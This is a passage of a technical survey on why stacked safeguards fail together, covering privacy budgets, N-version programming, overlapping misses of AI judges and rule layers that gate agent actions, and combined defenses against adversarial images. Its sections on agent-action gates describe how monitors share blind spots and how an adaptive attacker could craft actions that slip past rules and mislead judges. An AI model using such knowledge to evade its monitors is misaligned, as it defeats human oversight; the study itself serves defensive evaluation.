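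Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the result. The definition covers every possible database and result, and it makes no assumption about what the attacker already knows, which can include another hospital's table. Ganta and colleagues show that, whatever an attacker believed beforehand, the probabilities they assign after seeing the result differ by at most e^ε − 1 from those they would have assigned if any one person's data had been left out. For ε = 0.1, this is about 0.105. Canetti's universal composability also holds whatever else is running, but the protection from differential privacy weakens with each release, at a rate the data holder can calculate.

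The guarantee limits only what the release itself adds. If South keeps publishing exact diagnoses, North's noise can't stop South's table from exposing patients.

A privacy score has to measure the right thing as well as add up in a known way across releases. Suppose the definition limited the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. These scores would also add up, but a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes their full record, with their name, would score only 1/n. It would count as very private even though it always exposes someone. Limiting the ratio excludes this procedure, because the probability of publishing a person's record is zero if they aren't in the data.

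### Keeping the account

These theorems let an organization treat ε as a budget. It sets a total, subtracts the ε used by each release, and stops when nothing is left. To publish 100 counts with a total ε of 1, basic composition allows 0.01 for each, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 141. Steinke's form of advanced composition, with δ′ = 10^(−5), allows about 0.02 for each and reduces the noise to about 69. With either theorem, answering more queries within the same total makes each answer less accurate, and eventually the organization has to refuse further queries.

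Total privacy loss is also harder to track if analysts can choose how much to allow for each query as they go. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) points out that earlier theorems let analysts choose the queries adaptively but required the loss allowed for each one to be set in advance. It introduced privacy filters, which stop the queries before the total loss exceeds a preset limit, even when the amounts allowed depend on earlier answers. A filter that adds up the values of ε works without any extra privacy loss.

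Exact accounting methods track the whole distribution of possible privacy losses for each query, not only the maximum. With these methods, the seemingly natural rule of allowing a query whenever the exact total for the queries so far fits the budget can fail. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, and Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, proved this independently.

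Suppose an analyst asks one query and then chooses between two others, and either sequence would stay within the privacy budget. Which second query reveals more may depend on the first answer. An analyst who sees that answer before choosing can pick the more revealing query, so the whole interaction can exceed the budget even though each fixed sequence stays within it. Checking each sequence separately misses this, much as testing each attack separately can miss a combination.

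The damage is limited for the common symmetric kinds of query, where Regehr and colleagues prove that the privacy parameters worsen by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of queries. They also identify a gap in Tran and colleagues' proof about when the rule is safe, but the gap does not affect the finding that the rule can fail. Looser accounting methods, including the filters in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), avoid the problem.

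A budget also protects people only if it covers everyone who can ask. If North and South each allow a total of 1, patients of both hospitals face a total of up to 2, and neither hospital can see this from its own records. Within a single system, users can get around individual budgets by sharing their answers. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proves this for systems in which a language model answers questions from private documents. The users of k accounts belonging to the same customer, with n queries each, can together learn exactly what one analyst with kn queries could. By basic composition, ten accounts with a budget of 1 each therefore amount to one account with a budget of 10. Limits on how much a language model may leak to each user, discussed below, have the same problem.

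*Cookie Monster* (2024), which proposes a privacy system for measuring advertising, also shows that the privacy budgets of colluding companies add up. For the same reason, *DProvDB* (2023), a database system for several analysts, limits the total budget across all analysts as well as the budget for each.

Individual budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a draft web standard based on *Cookie Monster*, in which each browser keeps a separate budget for every advertiser. The guarantee for each advertiser assumed that the others did not affect its data. But a shoe company and a hat company may bid against each other for an ad slot on a news site, and their bids may depend on what each learned from earlier measurements. The shoe company's new data can then contain information from the hat company's results.

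Adding a shared limit to the individual budgets doesn't restore the individual guarantees. Whether the limit blocks one company's query depends on what the other companies asked, which depends on the answers they received, so even a refusal can leak information. In both cases, the privacy loss to a single company can grow in proportion to the number of companies.

Tholoniat and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee on one budget shared by all companies. With a shared budget, however, an attacker could register many web domains and use it up, leaving honest companies unable to measure anything. Their system therefore sets quotas for each site and limits how many sites can draw on the budget after a single user action, such as a visit or a click, so an attacker needs real user activity as well as extra domains. The draft standard now uses this method and lists the failures of separate budgets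 among its known limitations.

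## Programs and AI judges built separately that miss the same cases

Safeguards can also miss the same cases because those cases are hard for all of them. Software engineers debated this problem in the 1980s in connection with N-version programming, a way of making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer.

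The idea of using separately written programs as backups came from hardware, where a spare component can take over when another wears out. If failure rates multiplied, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus had put two separately written programs in charge of the slats and flaps on its A310. Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that each program no longer had to be very reliable, and someone even suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

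### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program also had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same common faults from all of them.

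The experimenters then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. Any wrong output counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed.

To see how many joint failures independence would produce, let p₁, …, p₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. The chance that none of them fails on a given input is

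P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

A similar sum gives P₁, the chance that exactly one fails, so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, the predicted count is about 127 inputs in a million. The actual count was about ten times higher, which is 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

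Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so having the same teachers doesn't explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent these faults either. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

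Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles that show three points lie on a line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, all on cases where the first also failed. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

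### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that the experiment used classroom programmers and a small problem, required no development method, and ran too few acceptance tests. They also pointed to their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

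Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, which is about whether programs fail on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, had caused failures on the same input. They found no test of independence in the published papers on the UCLA experiment. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left programmers less freedom to differ than the specification in the Knight and Leveson experiment. Their critics had put the length of that specification at six pages.

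This account comes from one side of the dispute, but a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities replicated the finding that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that reported this result. The evidence against independence is therefore strong for small programs of this kind.

Extra versions can still be worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the experimenters formed every possible group of three from the 27 programs and let the majority decide. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average was a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

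### Why independent work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x. This measures how difficult x is. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

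joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared mean is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Programmers who never communicate will therefore normally produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose two programs each have a 20% chance of failing on any input in the hard half and never fail on the easy half. Each program fails on 10% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of inputs. But the chance that both fail is 20% × 20% = 4% on the hard half and zero on the easy half, so they fail together on 2% of inputs. The extra percentage point equals the variance in the chance of failure across inputs. If the first program fails, the input must come from the hard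 half, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 10% to 20%.

If the average failure rate is still 10% but every program fails on the same tenth of the inputs and no others, the joint failure rate is also 10%, and a second program adds nothing. Testing one program would give the same average failure rate in both examples, so a developer can't use that rate alone to predict how much a second program will help.

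Adding more versions and taking a vote can make failure more likely. On an input that 60% of possible programs get wrong, a single program fails 60% of the time, the majority of three fails about 65% of the time, and the majority of a very large group almost always fails. Even when voting helps, it may take far more versions than it would if programs failed independently. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, programs fail on average on two inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent, a group of five would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the spread of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes 17.

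The model explains why programs fail together, but it rarely predicts how often they will in a new project. To measure θ(x), a developer would need many independently written programs for the same task. Joint failures are also hard to measure in very reliable systems because they are so rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming programs fail independently at the failure rates such systems require.

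### Deliberately different methods

Developers can also try to make different inputs hard for different programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, such as with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

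joint failure rate = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. Suppose method A produces programs that fail with chance 0.2 on half of the inputs, as before, and method B produces programs that fail with chance 0.2 on the other half. Each program fails on 10% of inputs, but the two never fail together. They would fail together on 1% of inputs if B's hard inputs were unrelated to A's, and on 2% if they were the same.

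Littlewood and colleagues caution that engineers can't currently assume the covariance will be negative in a real project. They mention only one negative result, from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers planted errors, and the programs from the 1986 experiment showed a positive correlation. They still expect failures to overlap less between programs built by different methods than between programs built by the same method. But if the second method produces much less reliable programs, using the better method twice may leave fewer joint failures, despite the greater overlap.

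The same formula applies when one AI model writes code and another checks it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) replaces the two difficulty functions with the chance that the first model introduces a flaw and the chance that the second misses it. To measure the overlap, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses the first model's flaws with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. A higher miss rate on the first model's flaws would mean the two models share blind spots. Using a checker from another company may not prevent this, because companies train their models on much of the same public data.

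### Shared errors in language models

AI coding agents have made the 1986 experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The tools included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and the languages were Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million further inputs, 27 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

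Changing the language or the tool didn't remove the overlap. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on about 24 inputs for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and had each failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1).

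Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. Two conditions in the specification require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. But if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes decided that the points didn't fit when they did.

Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A vote corrects a mistake made by only one of the three programs, but not one shared by two. Ron and colleagues studied only one problem and used each combination once, and they note that the models' training data overlap. The specification is also decades old, so some models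 may have seen it, or discussions of it, during training.

AI models can also share errors. According to a summary in Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models are worse at overseeing models whose errors resemble their own. According to Ghanem, it also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend continues, replacing a judge with a better model could lower its miss rate but make its errors overlap more with the others'.

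These studies measure somewhat different things. Matching wrong answers matter most when a system decides by vote. In a stack of safeguards, a harmful case gets past two judges if both miss it, even for different reasons, so the number to measure is how often both miss the same case (the joint miss rate).

### Rules and AI judges checking an agent's actions

Yang measured how often safeguards on AI agents miss the same cases. An agent can do damage with a single command, such as one that deletes a database, and developers often use gates to check each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested five gates on 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One gate was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic. Each gate could allow an action, warn about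 it, block it or send it to a human for review.

If reviews count as catches, two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2% (29 of 560). The formula for two layers gives a φ of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4% by itself, but it and one of those judges both missed only 1.3% (7 of 560), close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Combining that judge with the rules therefore let through far fewer harmful actions than combining it with the other judge, even though the rules alone missed more than the other judge did.

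To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate that the stack actually has:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so together they are worth about one and a third independent layers. Two layers that fail independently score 2, and a score above 2 means that each tends to catch what the other misses. The ranges across all the pairs were:

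| Pair | If reviews count as caught | If reviews count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Rule layer and one AI judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |

With reviews counted as misses, all four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers, less than two independent ones.

Like φ, this score depends on how far apart the two miss rates are. Two layers that miss 10% and 1% of cases and overlap completely score 1.33 instead of 1. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result. With reviews counted as misses, the lowest possible score was between 1.01 and 1.17 for every pair in the table, so unequal miss rates do not explain the gap between the two kinds of pair.

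Adding another company's model made little difference. Yang tested a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions. When reviews were counted as misses, its pairs with the other four judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, while pairs of Claude models scored between 1.22 and 1.32. The DeepSeek judge paired with the rule layer scored 1.83.

The judges' misses probably overlap because the judges find many of the same actions hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but the data don't show how much of the overlap this explains. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other gates missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on which gates went into the score and how reviews were counted. The rest could come from another shared weakness or from difficulty that the score did not capture.

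The results also do not prove that rules and judges are independent. Yang set a standard for independence before calculating the equivalence results, and none of the four rule-and-judge pairs met it after correction for multiple tests. There were too few joint misses to rule out a substantial association. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative association to a very strong positive one.

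On another team's collection of 558 risky code snippets, the rule layer missed 431, and the three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407. With reviews counted as misses, the misses of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. They overlapped less than those of the pairs of judges, but a developer who relied on the first results would have expected much better protection.

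### A better rule layer that added nothing

It seems natural to improve a stack by improving its weakest layer. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with reviews counted as misses. To find out what this did for the whole stack, Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the harmful actions that the group missed and the rule layer caught. Over the four groups, the total was 86 without the pack and 86 with it. (An action could count more than once if several groups missed it.)

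The pack made most of its difference on one set of actions, but all four judges had already caught every action it newly caught there, so those actions weren't getting through anyway. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, but still caught nine that groups of judges had missed. A fourth judge caught 22, far fewer than the rule layer, although the two had about the same miss rate when used alone.

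On the same set of actions, the pack also lowered the rule layer's scores for equivalent layers when paired with each of the four judges, from 1.75–2.05 to 1.56–1.88. The stack was no less safe, because the joint misses did not change. The scores fell because the rule layer missed fewer actions by itself, so a larger share of its remaining misses were ones that a judge also missed. A developer can use the score to find layers that overlap, but needs the joint miss rate to know how many harmful actions get through.

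A layer also has to catch a good share of the harmful actions to be useful, however independent it is. In two of Yang's three sets of actions, one that developers had used to tune the rules and another where they had patched the rules after failures, the rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions. In the third set, which covered cloud systems and other areas that the rules were not written for, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Even if its misses there were independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of the harmful actions that the judge missed.

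### When a request for review counts as a catch

The gate has four possible verdicts, not just allow and block, and one of them sends the action to a human. Sending a harmful action to a human counts as catching it only if someone is there to review the action and stop it.

GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than the other gates. If reviews count as catches, it missed only 1.4% of harmful actions and was by far the most accurate judge. If they count as misses, its miss rate was 9.8%, about the same as some of the others. Of the 21 catches it appeared to add to those of the three Claude judges, 13 were blocks and eight were requests for review.

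Yang lists five conclusions that reversed when the counting rule changed, though some only weakened. For example, pairs that included GPT-5.5 seemed to overlap less than pairs of Claude models, which looked like a benefit of using models from two companies, but about half of that gap disappeared when reviews counted as misses. Counting reviews as catches made GPT-5.5 look better in every case. A developer with human reviewers could count some reviews as catches, but would first have to measure how often the reviewers stop harmful actions. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang reports results under both rules.

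Yang requested one version of Claude Opus for the tests, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. Usually, only the log of which model had replied showed the change. A developer who doesn't keep such a log may publish results for a mixture of judges without knowing it. Yang later repeated the tests with fixed versions of the three Claude models. Some miss rates changed a good deal, but the gap between pairs of judges and rule-and-judge pairs remained. With reviews counted as misses, pairs of judges scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and rule-and-judge pairs between 1.88 and 2.18.

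None of these tests included an adaptive attacker. Because the rules are fixed patterns, an attacker who knows them can write a harmful action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to get past. The attacker could also write the action's text to mislead the judge. So even if a rule layer and a judge rarely miss the same action in a fixed test set, both may miss one designed to evade them. The study of seven safeguards discussed below measured correlation under attack.

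## Image classifiers with several defenses, facing mixed attacks

Researchers have tested whether combined defenses protect image classifiers from attackers who design each input to get past all of them. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still see the same thing. For example, small changes to some pixels might make a program that reads handwritten digits mistake a 4 for a 9. By 2017 researchers had proposed many defenses and broken most of them, but it was still possible that several weak defenses would be strong together.

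### Weak defenses combined

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three combinations of defenses in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their attacker knew every detail of the classifier and its defenses, and adapted the attack to them. For each image, the attack searched for the smallest change that would fool the classifier and get past the defenses. The size of this change, called the distortion, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A stronger defense forces the attacker to distort the image more.

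One of the combinations, feature squeezing, simplifies an image in two ways. Reducing the number of colors removes small changes to many pixels. Smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors, removes large changes to a few pixels. The system classifies the original and both simplified versions, and rejects the image if the results differ too much. Against attacks that took no account of the defense, its designers had found it 99.74% accurate at telling altered images from ordinary ones. The adaptive attack beat it on every image, with these average distortions:

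| Defense | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photos (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colors alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, combined in a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, fooling the combination took 23.3% more distortion than fooling its stronger defense alone. On the photos it took less. This is odd because an image that gets past the combined detector should nearly always fool the classifier after color reduction too. The search against color reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked. These figures are the smallest distortions the attack found, and smaller ones may exist.

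Another defense used 21 digit classifiers, one that recognized all ten digits and 20 that each specialized in some of them. Its designers hoped that no image would fool all the classifiers. For every image, the attack made all the relevant classifiers agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit. The average distortion was 2.50, which is 81.2% more than for a single classifier.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. The first was a classifier trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones, the second did the same using the inner layers of the network under attack, and the third measured how unusual an image looked in that network's final hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the network without detectors. He and colleagues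 put the increase at 60% and describe the changes as still imperceptible. They give no figure for the best detector alone but report that beating all three took "nearly as little distortion" as beating the strongest.

The gain was small partly because images built to fool one detector often fooled the others:

| Images built to fool | Fooled image detector | Fooled inner-layer detector | Fooled final-layer detector |
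|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The final-layer detector added little, because an attacker who had beaten either of the others had usually beaten it too. The other two overlapped less, but an attacker can target both at once. He et al. merged the three detectors into one by taking the highest of their scores, then ran the same kind of search against it, so the attacker had one slightly harder problem to solve instead of three separate ones.

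The experiments were small, with at most 100 images from each dataset, but a more recent ensemble also failed under adaptive attack. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines the outputs of a classifier's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The defense had looked strong because its randomness and its way of combining outputs masked the gradients that attack programs use to find effective changes to an image.

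### Resisting more than one kind of change

Developers usually make a classifier robust through adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with the correct labels. This normally protects against one type of change. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied classifiers that face several types. They tested spread-out noise (ℓ∞), which can change every pixel but only slightly, and concentrated noise (ℓ1), which has a limit on the total change and so can change a few pixels a lot. They also tested small rotations and shifts of the whole image. A classifier trained only against spread-out noise correctly classified 71.0% of CIFAR-10 images under that noise, but only 16.4% under concentrated noise.

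They proved that in a simple setting no classifier can resist both kinds of noise. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, a strong feature that equals y most of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. If d is 10,000 and α is 2, then η is 0.02, so a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

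Concentrated noise with a total size of 2 can flip the strong feature without changing the weak ones. Spread-out noise of size 2η, or 0.04 here, can reverse the evidence from all the weak features without changing the strong one. In both cases, the strong feature and the weak features then indicate different classes.

Suppose the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. This could be a +1 example after concentrated noise or a −1 example after spread-out noise, and the two look exactly alike. Let p be the chance that the classifier answers +1 here, and q the chance that it answers +1 in the opposite case, where the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If both labels are equally common,

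accuracy under spread-out noise = ½(1 + q − p)

accuracy under concentrated noise = ½(1 + p − q)

These add up to 1, so the average accuracy against the two attacks is at most 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier can resist spread-out noise by relying on the strong feature, or concentrated noise by relying on the weak ones, but it can't do both.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for spread-out noise and rotations or shifts. In one version, with shifts of up to three pixels, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under noise and another can do so under shifts, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error across the two attacks.

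The trade-off was milder on real images. Training against several types of attack usually added 5–10 percentage points of error, compared with training a separate classifier for each. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against both kinds of noise classified 61.1% of images correctly when the attacker could choose the worse kind for each image. It could have reached 66.2% without any trade-off, while the best classifier trained against only one kind scored 53.1%.

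On the digits, training against three kinds of noise at once worked much worse. Classifiers trained against one kind reached 71.8% to 91.1% accuracy against it, but the best classifier trained against all three reached only 52.4% against the worst of the three. Joint training had partly led the classifier to mask its gradients, so it looked more robust than it was until the experimenters used attacks that don't need gradients.

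Most images that withstood one type of attack also withstood the others. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, much as some inputs are easier for every program in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### When a blend beats both pure attacks

An attacker who can choose either type for each image still uses only one at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also considered a blend, which uses a fraction β of one type's budget and 1 − β of the other's.

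A two-dimensional example shows how a blend can succeed where both pure attacks fail. Imagine that an image has just two values, x and y, which both start at 0. Attack A can raise x by up to 1, and attack B can raise y by up to 1. The classifier makes a mistake wherever x·y is greater than 0.2:

| Attack | Point reached (x, y) | x·y | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with its full budget | (1, 0) | 0 | Right |
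| B with its full budget | (0, 1) | 0 | Right |
| Half of each budget | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | Wrong |

Any mix that uses about 28% to 72% of the budget on A succeeds. A developer could test each attack alone at every strength without seeing a mistake.

The example depends on a curved boundary between right and wrong answers. With a straight boundary, the blend's effect would be a weighted average of the effects of A and B at full strength, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for the same reason, blending two kinds of noise is no more effective against a linear classifier than using the better kind alone.

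They also give a case where blending makes defense impossible. In the setting with one strong feature and many weak ones, they allow concentrated noise of size 3 or spread-out noise of size 1.5η. Either attack alone leaves some usable evidence, so a suitable nonlinear classifier is still right at least 65% of the time against the worse of the two. An attacker who blends them can use a third of the allowed concentrated noise to set the strong feature to 0, and two-thirds of the allowed spread-out noise to shift the mean of every weak feature to 0. The resulting input contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than chance.

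Rotations and shifts are different, because blending them with noise can help even against a linear classifier. A small shift may do as much damage as the largest one allowed, so the attacker can spend the rest of the budget on noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested blends on classifiers that they had already trained against both types:

| Images | Types of change | Accuracy under the worse type | Accuracy under a blend |
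|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Spread-out noise; rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spread-out noise; rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spread-out noise; concentrated noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

On MNIST, the blend raised the error rate from 16.2% to 37.4%. Blending two kinds of noise raised it by only about three points, probably because neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in an image. The danger of a blend therefore depends on which attacks it combines, and the same may be true of composite jailbreaks. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extended adversarial training to blends of changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation.

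### Recent results

Robustness to one type of noise is still a poor guide to robustness to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Their accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across several kinds of noise than under spread-out noise alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst kind. Models trained against spread-out noise were consistently weakest against concentrated noise.

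Training against one attack can also help or hurt against another, depending on which comes first. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started with a classifier that resisted spread-out noise, trained it briefly against various attacks, and measured how its robustness to 21 attacks changed. Training on noise helped against most semantic attacks, which alter properties such as color, but training on most semantic attacks tended to make the classifier less robust to noise.

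New methods have brought modest gains. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing training method, and reports the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against the worst of three kinds of noise. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used several specialized versions, called experts, of some of a network's layers, and a router that picks one expert for each input. This raised accuracy against the worst of three kinds of noise from 15.86% to 18.23% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.52% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a set of more detailed photos. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) concludes that joint training, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles still bring only limited gains.

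An attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang warn that an attacker could steer an image to the expert that is weakest against the noise in it. They therefore leave out the best specialists, which are very good against one kind of noise but poor against another.

### Defenses that weaken one another

Defenses against different threats can also conflict. A model's owner may watermark it by training it to give planted answers to certain images, so that the owner can later recognize a stolen copy. Adversarial training tends to suppress these answers, so a developer who uses it to make the model more robust may lose the means to prove ownership. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested six pairs of protections and found conflicts in three: model watermarking with adversarial training, model watermarking with differential privacy,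 and adversarial training with a way of marking datasets to detect unauthorized use.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes Def\Con, a way to predict such conflicts without running experiments. It checks whether a later defense removes a weakness that an earlier one relies on, as adversarial training does with planted answers, or overrides changes that the earlier one made. An older rule was that two defenses work together if and only if developers apply them at different stages, such as before, during or after training.

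On eight combinations from earlier research, Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 40% for the older rule. On 30 combinations that Duddu and colleagues tested, it scored 86%, compared with 36%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the combinations that work and those that conflict, so guessing would score 50%, which is better than the older rule did on either set. Def\Con is useful for choosing which combinations to try first, but with an accuracy of 86%, developers would still need to test the ones they choose.

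In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a framework that automates this testing. They surveyed 35 defenses and ran 11 of them in more than 700 combinations, all on CIFAR-10 with one small network. They counted a conflict when a measure of performance got worse by more than 2%. Their results agreed with earlier findings on 12 of the 15 pairs they compared and contradicted them on two. Earlier studies had disagreed about the remaining pair, so the results agreed with some findings and contradicted others. One contradiction was with Def\Con, which had predicted that adversarial training would not conflict with fingerprinting, a way to identify stolen models by their existing behavior. Sharma and colleagues tested the same two techniques and found a conflict.

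Testing defenses in pairs can also miss conflicts that appear only when a third is added. Sharma and colleagues combined watermarking with the removal of outliers, which are unusual or possibly poisoned training examples. With only these two defenses, the order made no difference. When they added adversarial training, the watermark survived much better if outlier removal came first.

Some combinations of defenses helped. Removing outliers before adversarial training improved the scores of both defenses by more than 5%. Using one robustness technique during training and another afterward made models much more robust than either did alone. Changing when a defense was applied could also remove a conflict, since a robustness technique applied after training did not harm fingerprinting.

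These gains may not hold against an adaptive attacker. *Landseer* takes its attackers from the individual defenses, each meant for one defense. It also assumes that combining threats creates no new kind of attack that the combined defenses would fail to stop. Tramèr and Boneh's blends show that this assumption can be wrong, since they lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained against both attacks in the blend. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls defense against simultaneous or successive attacks a critical open problem. It recommends testing defenses against several attacks at once, with at least one adaptive attacker.

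## Jailbreak techniques combined in one prompt

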